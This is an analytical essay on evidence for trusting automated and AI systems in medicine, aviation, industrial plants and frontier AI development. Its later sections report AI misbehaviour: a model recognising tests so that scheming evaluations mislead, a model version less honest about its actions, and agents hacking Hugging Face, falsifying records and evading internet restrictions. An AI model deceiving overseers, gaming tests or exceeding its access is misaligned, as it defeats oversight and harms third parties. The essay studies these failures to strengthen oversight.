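The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 72% of the plans, public documents gave all four elements the study looked for, including how users would learn of a change.

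The researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this limitation in discussing a European proposal to adopt similar plans.

IMVARIA updated Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose a lung-scarring disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, by adding a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, meaning the new version detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Either gain could be due to chance, but the plan did not require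 an improvement. The new version had to meet the original's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and score no more than 10 percentage points below the original on either measure.

The 10-point margin is loose for sensitivity, since a loss of 10 points from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the old version found. The measured change was well inside the margin, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. A bigger concern is that IMVARIA had already used these 300 patients to validate the first version. If it keeps reusing them, it risks fitting the software to this particular group. Several of the researchers also work for IMVARIA, so an independent test on new patients would be more convincing.

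### Devices without a clinical study

IDx-DR had far more testing than many AI devices get. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices, 96.2% of them through the 510(k) route, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not necessarily have to test it prospectively (on new patients, under a study plan written in advance).

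*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Of these, 218 had no clinical performance study, and for another 180 it was unclear from the public documents whether there was one. The other 505 had a study, but some studies use stored scans or records, so the number of devices without prospective testing must be higher than 218. The documents are often too vague for an exact count. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found details of the study design for only four of 13 recalled devices with a reported study.

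### Reading the recall figures

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), accounting for 182 recall entries. Of these entries, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the entries came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

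These numbers are worrying, but they do not measure harm to patients. A recall may mean only that the manufacturer corrects the software or instructions while hospitals keep using the device. The 182 entries include repeat recalls of the same device, and only about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

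A recall can be a sign that a company monitors its products well. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies may sell more units and have more staff to investigate complaints, so they would find more faults in equally good products.

Ren and colleagues reported that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so some of the recalls they counted may reflect ordinary equipment faults more than inadequate testing of the AI.

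The link between missing clinical evidence and recalls is also less certain in the newer study. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with hardware and no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Neither paper establishes that clinical studies prevent recalls, though they may well do so.

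A low recall rate would not show that the devices are safe either. *AEGIS* explains that the FDA's adverse event database does not capture a gradual loss of accuracy caused by changes in a hospital's patients or scanners, because such a decline is not a reportable event. Individual errors can also go unnoticed. The people whom IDx-DR wrongly clears cannot be told apart from those it correctly clears, and most will not find out until a later examination or until their sight gets worse.

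Among the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the most commonly reported type of problem concerned how people used them. Twelve devices had such problems, slightly more than had reported software problems. A trial with trained staff can easily miss problems of use, because they depend on what users expect the device to do and how closely users check it.

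## How pilots, operators and the public come to rely on automation

How closely people check an automated system depends partly on how much they trust it. In the best-known account of this, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the autopilot engaged. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not fully determine it. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may still fly by hand if there is no time to set it up, and an overworked pilot may hand a task to a system they doubt.

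### What trust depends on

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting automation under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. A pilot might trust autoland because it has landed well on every previous flight, because they understand how it follows the radio beams, or because its designers built it for landing in fog.

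Trust that rests on only one of these supports tends to be fragile. After one bad landing, a pilot who knows only that autoland has always worked has little to go on. A pilot who understands the radio beams that guide autoland may trace the problem to a taxiing aircraft that disturbed them, and become more careful only when that could happen again. Pilots will probably have to judge a learned component mainly by its performance.

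Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Passengers probably trust airliners for similar reasons.

### Over-use, disuse and calibrated trust

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation more than it deserves, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for a full day before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

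Calibrated trust avoids both too much trust and too little, but getting the general level right is not enough. Pilots should trust a camera system that misses one runway in 10,000 much more than one that misses one in 100. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how closely differences in trust match differences in capability. Trust should also vary between a system's functions, and from one moment to the next as conditions change. Kraus (2019) noted in *The More You Know* that there was still rather little research on how people arrive at calibrated trust.

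### Missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experiment to measure the harm from too much trust in automation. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

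For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of system.

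Participants seem to have stopped checking because the system was predictable and they had other things to do, not because they were unable to monitor it. Airline pilots may be more careful, since the sessions were short and a failure on a personal computer hurts nobody. But pilots also work for years with automation that fails far less often than any laboratory system, because researchers have to stage enough failures to measure. That probably makes the problem worse.

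People who trust automation readily may monitor it better than sceptics do. Lee and See describe another experiment with constant automation, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of failures, and those who scored low detected 18.7%. Perhaps people who trust readily are also better at adjusting their trust. If so, an airline that used such a questionnaire to select sceptical pilots might get pilots who notice fewer failures.

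A related problem, automation bias, occurs when a system gives advice. A person may fail to act because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). For example, a pilot using PilotEye might not look for a glider because the display is empty. A person may also follow the system's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission), as the pilot would by turning away from a false target without checking that the new path is clear.

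The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams. Two pilots looking at the same display, which both have long found accurate, are likely to miss many of the same errors.

Supervising a machine that rarely needs help can be tiring as well as dull, so inattention may not be the only reason people get worse at it. In a driving simulator, people supervising a partly automated car got worse at spotting hazards during a 40-minute drive, and they reported high workload and stress.

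### Pilots' skills without automation

A pilot who notices a failure must still be able to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls), and then by hand from the basic instruments. In a separate test, they navigated by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route.

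These are the results for keeping to an assigned altitude, where an error means straying by more than 300 feet:

| Condition | Assignments missed | Average size of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, during arrival | 1 of 48 | 740 feet |
| By hand with flight director, during arrival | 5 of 48 | 968 feet |
| By hand from basic instruments, during arrival | 5 of 48 | 732 feet |
| Navigating without the flight management computer | 5 of 32 | 4,686 feet |

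The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They had more trouble when they were busy. While climbing away from an abandoned approach by hand, they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

Navigation errors were much larger. Holding an altitude is not that difficult, so a pilot who is more than 4,000 feet from the assigned altitude has probably lost track of where the aircraft should be. None of the 16 pilots practised navigating by beacon without the computer's route to refer to. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight up to date was "flat-out intellectual work".

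Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures. They introduced errors into the pilot's heading indicator and altimeter, and later made every airspeed display wrong. The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with recognising failures and navigating than with flying by hand.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, but 7% of the time when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at the mental tasks without it.

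The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation, so it cannot show that automation caused the errors. Its results are consistent with a 1971 study in which trained pilots who did not fly for four months kept most of their control skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight. Casner and colleagues also told the copilot not to offer advice or point out problems. On a real flight, a copilot might have caught some of the mistakes.

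### What a supervised record leaves out

The accident rate of an automated system supervised by a person is the rate at which the system makes dangerous errors multiplied by the share of those errors the person fails to correct. Accident records show only this combined rate.

Suppose an airline makes 300,000 flights with a new system and has no accidents. By the 3/n bound, the system and its pilots together have at most one accident in 100,000 flights. If the pilots correct 99% of the system's dangerous errors, the system could still be making one such error every 1,000 flights. An airline that removed the pilots because of this record could then have an accident every 1,000 flights.

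Improving the system may also reduce accidents less than engineers expect. If it improves to one dangerous error in 10,000 flights, but pilots who now see fewer errors correct only 90% of those errors, the accident rate stays at one in 100,000 flights.

The airline could separate the two rates by counting the errors that pilots correct, as long as it could tell necessary corrections from unnecessary ones. But the better the system is, the longer it takes to learn how often pilots correct its errors. To be 95% confident that they correct at least 90% of errors, the airline would need to see them correct 29 in a row. At one error every 1,000 flights, that takes about 29,000 flights, and at one in a million it takes about 29 million. The pilots' habits would probably change long before then. Simulators can produce failures much faster, but pilots in a simulator expect trouble, as did the test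 pilots whose reaction times Boeing relied on for the 737 MAX.

### Training, alerts and displays

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Training is more promising for preserving skills, because the 747 pilots retained the control skills they had once learned well. Mental skills need more regular practice, such as navigating without the computer in a simulator. US rules on recent experience limit how long a pilot can go without flying on instruments, but they don't ensure this practice, because a pilot can fly every week and leave all the navigation to the computer.

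Alerts help with the failures that designers expected, but people also come to rely on the alerts. The automation in the 1993 experiment was an alerting system, and the failures people overlooked were the ones it did not report. The 747 pilots had difficulties when the failure warnings were switched off, which suggests that they too had come to depend on the warnings.

Changing the work may be more effective. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation better when its reliability varied, or when monitoring was their only task. Airlines would not deliberately make their equipment less reliable, but they could return some tasks to the crew at intervals, or free one pilot from other duties during an automatic landing. Casner and colleagues thought that pilots might keep their mental skills by supervising actively, for example by working out when to begin the descent and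 comparing their answer with the computer's. The evidence for this is the link with wandering thoughts, which is only a correlation.

Displays can also give people better grounds for trust. Lee and See recommend making a system's performance, process and purpose easier to see. A runway-detection system could draw its detected outline over the camera image, so that the pilot can see if it has mistaken a road for the runway.

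Other design choices can raise trust without giving people better grounds for it. Lee and See cite research in which people accepted software more readily if its manner resembled their own personality. Dominant people preferred a computer that told them what they should "definitely" do, and submissive people preferred one that said "perhaps".

### What aviation professionals accept

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey of 231 aviation professionals, who rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of AI in eight hypothetical situations. EASA recruited them through its own AI community and online, and the survey closed in January 2024. About three-quarters worked directly with AI, so they were not a cross-section of the industry. Their ratings averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Berlenga gives the midpoint of the scale as 3.5, but it is 4, so the average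 was only 0.4 above neutral.

EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* says that two-thirds of respondents did not accept at least one situation. Berlenga's count is 171 of 231, or 74%. Both figures make respondents seem more opposed than their answers were, because a single mild objection ("will tend to not accept this situation") was enough to count and people had eight chances to object. Between 20% and 49% objected to each of the five situations on physiological monitoring, go-arounds, maintenance, loss of skill and teamwork with AI. If those objections had been unrelated, about 89% of people would have objected to at least one of the five.

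The situation with 49% concerned respondents' confidence in their own skills, so it was also not really about accepting AI. It described an air traffic controller who had supervised an AI system for years and had to take over after a cyberattack. The survey asked whether respondents accepted that they were "ready to perform without the AI-based system support". Almost half did not, although the imaginary controller trained in a simulator every three months. The 747 experiment suggests that their doubts were justified.

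In another situation, an AI system could begin a go-around by itself, and the pilot could override it. Among those who answered each question, 59% trusted it to be at least as safe as a pilot, but only 50% would accept it and 34% would not. Some who objected asked who would be to blame if an automatic go-around killed people. One pointed out that a pilot may have good reason to continue an approach after exceeding a limit, and predicted that the system would cause more go-arounds.

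Respondents had firmer views about regulation than about the technology. Ninety-three percent wanted rules on the ethical questions raised by a system that monitored pilots' heart and brain activity.

### Public attitudes

EASA has also prepared a survey of the general public for 2026. According to the Romanian news site Money.ro, it covers landing drones automatically, planning air traffic before flights, predicting maintenance faults, taxiing aircraft automatically, and planning airport operations such as gate assignments. EASA wants to compare the results with those from professionals, but most of the situations differ between the two surveys, so a gap between the groups might reflect the different questions more than different attitudes. EASA says the results will not decide whether it authorises a system, and that a technology the public accepts will still have to pass every test.

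In 2021 EASA surveyed 4,000 people in six European metropolitan areas about delivery drones and air taxis, and 83% had a positive attitude after watching a video, according to AINonline's *EASA Surveys Europeans To Assess Public Acceptance of Urban Air Mobility* (2021). No European city had an electric air taxi service at the time, so hardly anyone can have based their answer on experience of one. The survey was useful for predicting demand and identifying concerns such as noise and safety, but it did not measure whether an air taxi would be safe.

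Even when a survey is used only to measure attitudes, its results depend heavily on its questions. Two published questionnaires, both meant to measure trust in automation, are only weakly related, so a system could score well on one and badly on the other.

People's behavior is better evidence of their willingness to use automation than their survey answers are. Waymo's passengers take more than a million rides a month in California. If a poll found that riders trusted driverless cars more than other people did, it would not show that riding had increased their trust, because people who already trusted the cars would be more likely to ride.

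Passengers cannot learn much about safety from their own rides. Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, and if they were ten times as dangerous, nearly every passenger's experience would be the same.

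## Evidence about general-purpose AI models in safety-critical work

People who use a language model every day notice some of its mistakes, but like Waymo's passengers, they see too few cases to learn how often it makes a rare and dangerous one. A driverless car performs one task, so researchers can count its crashes per mile. A language model is general-purpose, meaning that its developers did not build it for one specified function. The same model may help with a school essay and summarise a patient's records, so there is no obvious unit of use for counting its failures.

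### Advice and control

The evidence required for a model depends on how its output is used. Many hospitals use language models to draft consultation notes, which a doctor then corrects. Most uses in cockpits and air traffic control are still proposals. A model might find the right page of the manual when an unfamiliar warning appears, or suggest a heading for a controller to pass on to a pilot. In all these cases the model is advising, because a person decides whether to act on its output. It would be controlling if its output went straight to an autopilot or an insulin pump.

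A controller who is busy or has come to trust the model may stop checking its suggestions, which gives the model control in practice even though no one has changed the software.

The most explicit guidance is for industrial plants. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks.

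CISA sorts a plant's systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. Plants typically use language models at the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant. At levels 0 to 3, they typically use narrower learned models, for example to spot early signs that a machine is failing. CISA recommends that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection into the control network.

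CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, it says, and language models can invent plausible but false information that could mislead operators. Where AI does influence equipment, CISA wants a person involved and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below a set threshold.

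CISA also tells operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. When faults are rare, even a fairly accurate model can produce many more false alarms than real ones. If one of 10,000 daily readings indicates a real fault and the model wrongly flags 1% of the others, operators will get about 100 false alarms for each real one and may soon stop checking them carefully.

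The agencies rely heavily on human oversight, but they also warn that operators may depend too much on AI and lose the skills to run the plant without it. They propose training operators, including practice in checking the AI against other sensors and their own senses. The psychological experiments on pilots suggest this training will help less than one would hope.

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how low a language model's failure rate must be for it to be acceptable. Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, so the agencies may eventually need to revise their judgement. But a plant that wanted to ignore that judgement would need evidence of how well a model handles the plant's own safety decisions, which developers' published scores mostly don't measure.

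### Capability tests without a failure condition

A capability test measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks, such as medical exam questions or programming problems. Aviation engineers start by asking what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. Nobody can assess the effects of failure this way for a model without a specified function, because they depend on how the model is used. Suppose a model confuses milligrams with micrograms once in 5,000 answers. In an essay, the mistake loses the student a mark. In a reference tool for nurses, it could kill a patient, and in a pump with a strict dose limit, it might only set off an alarm. Without a specified use, the developer cannot grade the severity of the failure, so it has no basis for deciding how often to permit it.

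A hospital can solve much of this problem by specifying the model's function, such as checking a new prescription against the patient's other drugs. It can then assess the hazards, define the operating domain and collect representative cases. If the model catches every dangerous interaction in 3,000 cases that contain one, the 3/n bound supports a claim that it misses no more than one in 1,000. This is useful evidence about the prescription checker, but not about the model in general.

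Randomness means that testing takes more work. CISA notes that engineers usually design language models to vary their answers to the same question. If a model answers a particular question dangerously 2% of the time, a tester who asks it once will probably see nothing wrong. The tester would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer at least once.

Short tests can also miss problems that appear in long tasks. Suppose a model takes an unauthorised action once in 10,000 steps on average. A 20-step test would have a 0.2% chance of including at least one such action, while a 5,000-step task would have a 39% chance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited use inside the company in ways that tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built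 new tests from the failures. It concluded that tests should match real use in both the mix of tasks and their length. The test pictures for a runway camera must match real use too.

A good test result for one version of a model may not apply to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse in two respects than GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI found these problems in testing, but a hospital that had approved a prescription checker built on the older model would have had little reason to assume that the newer one was at least as safe.

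### Models that recognise tests

Even a test with the right mix of tasks can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3, then one of its leading models, to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%.

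However, the reasoning the model wrote before acting often included statements that the situation was probably a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests, and that part would disappear in real use.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of those, but misbehaves in 5% of the cases it treats as real. The tests would show an average misbehaviour rate of 0.59%, while the rate in real use would be about 5%, more than eight times as high. Running more tests would make the 0.59% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate. The desert test of an icing-prone sensor had a similar flaw, but an engineer could fix that by testing in ice. Fixing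 the flaw here requires tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work.

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that reasoned at length about how the test would score them and continued the attack partly because they were mistaken about the scoring. Test results might therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use, so an assessor cannot correct for the difference by adding a margin in one direction.

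OpenAI has since proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also wants to hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders during training, so that the model is not rewarded for reasoning that merely looks good. These measures are sensible, but they depend on the written reasoning being reliable. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. If a model recognised tests but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, it would appear to have stopped recognising them.

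### Safety cases written by developers

Because no single test is enough, some researchers want developers to put their evidence together in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A worked template from the same year, *Safety case template for frontier AI* by Goemans and colleagues, deals with hacking. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

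- **Main claim:** the model does not have abilities that create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
- **Risk models:** the developer identifies the ways in which someone could use the model to cause serious harm.
- **Proxy tasks:** for each of these, the developer chooses tasks that the model would have to manage if it could really help with the attack.
- **Test results:** the model fails at the tasks, even when testers give it good tools and try hard to make it succeed.

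A critic can dispute any step, for example by describing an attack that the proxy tasks don't cover. But the argument works only if the model can't do the tasks. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The developer of a model like that has to argue that safeguards will contain it or that it will not misuse its abilities, and failures on proxy tasks are not evidence for either claim.

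*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The documents would explain how training discourages bad behaviour, how the computers running the model contain it, and how monitors detect trouble. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the complexity of new models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

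A training run suits a safety case in one way, because it takes place on known computers under the developer's control. The guidelines do not cover deployment, when a model may be used in a waterworks or a hospital. "Alignment safety cases" concern whether a model will act as its developers intend. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes them for diverging from the methods that other industries have established.

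Developers may also look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism of safety cases in 2011. For example, after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, the official review found that the people preparing its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had identified hazards but left about 40% of them unresolved.

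OpenAI's guidelines offer a reasonable answer to this criticism. After the training team writes its case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training run. Auditors have enough access to check the claims, and senior leaders are held accountable for the case in their performance reviews. These details come from *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 published on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

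The dissenter and everyone with a veto still work for the company, as did the Boeing employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA. Publishing the dissent reports, or at least the number of vetoes, would make it easier to judge whether the arrangement works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases internally by November 2026, and describes review by an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee.

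### The Hugging Face investigation

The July break-in led to the most detailed public investigation so far of a general-purpose model's failure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the resulting pressure on the company. OpenAI promised a technical report but at first gave no date.

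OpenAI led the investigation of its own systems. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion, and a board committee oversaw the work. In July it announced that it had also invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and the outside researchers published separate reports on 26 August, 36 days after the company disclosed its involvement, which is very fast by aviation's standards.

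The outside team consisted of three people, who spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms:

- The team received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.
- METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.
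- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.
- OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat, were outside the scope.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited METR's team back twice, the second time to provide more complete data after METR had pointed out gaps. The records were so long that the team had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR also admitted it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stood by its conclusions.

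The investigators found causes that would have been hard to discover from the outcome alone. The test had 898 hacking problems, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents had learned to keep trying and had no safe way to stop. The developers had rewarded persistence without adequately specifying its limits, which resembles the aviation failures that came from faulty requirements.

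METR also found that agents had tampered with the evidence, falsifying small parts of about 7% of the records it examined. An airliner's systems may send false data to its flight recorder, but not to hide what happened. OpenAI's September guidelines call for storing records where nobody can alter them afterwards, which seems a minimum condition for trusting any later investigation.

The scope excluded what may have been the most important organisational question, which was why a warning within OpenAI got lost. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn the significance of what the team had seen. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the lapse itself, but no outsider had the job of answering that question. The outside panel on the 737 MAX looked into this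 kind of question.

METR considered the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* disagreed and wanted a neutral body to be given the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the results. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

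OpenAI paused some training, isolated its research computers more thoroughly and stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. It also extended its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing required for the work it covers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. Staff should then stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been quick enough to interrupt a break-in that lasted days, but it would be far too slow for a run-time safeguard on a model controlling a chemical plant.

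The changes did not prevent another lapse. In September an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The consequences were much less serious this time, and OpenAI reacted faster, but an investigator would want to know why the earlier review had missed the gap.

In aviation, reporting systems protect people who disclose mistakes. On 1 October it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The researchers said they had acted within their duties, and OpenAI said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, other employees may now be more hesitant to talk to investigators.

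### Who can compel evidence

Everything METR saw, it saw because OpenAI agreed. A few laws will give outsiders firmer rights, though most of the relevant duties have not begun:

| Arrangement | Legally binding | What it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Yes | Uses such as safety components in water or electricity supply | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Yes | Products such as medical devices | August 2028 |
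| Illinois audit law | Yes | Audits of AI developers | 2028 |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls and outside auditors | Signed September 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | By agreement only | Assessments within an agreed scope | November 2026 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on how a model is used, so they can apply even though a general-purpose model has no specified function. A company that adapts a general-purpose system to run a safety component in a power network takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. It must assess the risks, keep technical records and logs, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust enough. Authorities can demand the documents.

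For most of the listed uses, however, the company assesses its own compliance. European standards bodies are writing the technical standards that would define terms such as "accurate", and the EU postponed the duties partly because those standards were late. Aircraft come mainly under EASA's own rules for learned components.

American law has so far focused on the developers of the largest models. California requires them to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Illinois will also require audits. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, which METR's investigation did not attempt. But a company can pass an audit and still be unsafe if its promises are weak.

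There is no comparable federal law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. In the meantime, six technology companies have signed the White House accord, which nobody can enforce in court.

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give such evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Among them, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess the quality of the company's tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

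Apollo's assessment is the closest to an independent check of a safety case. Six people will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not encourage the model to work against its developers, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that the model has not attempted it in use at OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims are much more persuasive together than alone, because a model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them might still be caught working against its developers in ordinary use.

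OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removal affects its conclusions. These terms are better than a simple right to redact. But the four evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers consider this a retreat from Altman's pledge, and judging by the published terms, they seem to be right.

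### Whether to certify general-purpose models like aircraft

Critics of aviation-style certification can argue that AI models change too quickly for it. OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month, while PilotEye, which has one modest function, was still uncertified almost four years after Avidyne applied. If a regulator took even a year to review each model, it would be approving models that were already obsolete. Companies might also stop issuing safety improvements, because each would need a new approval.

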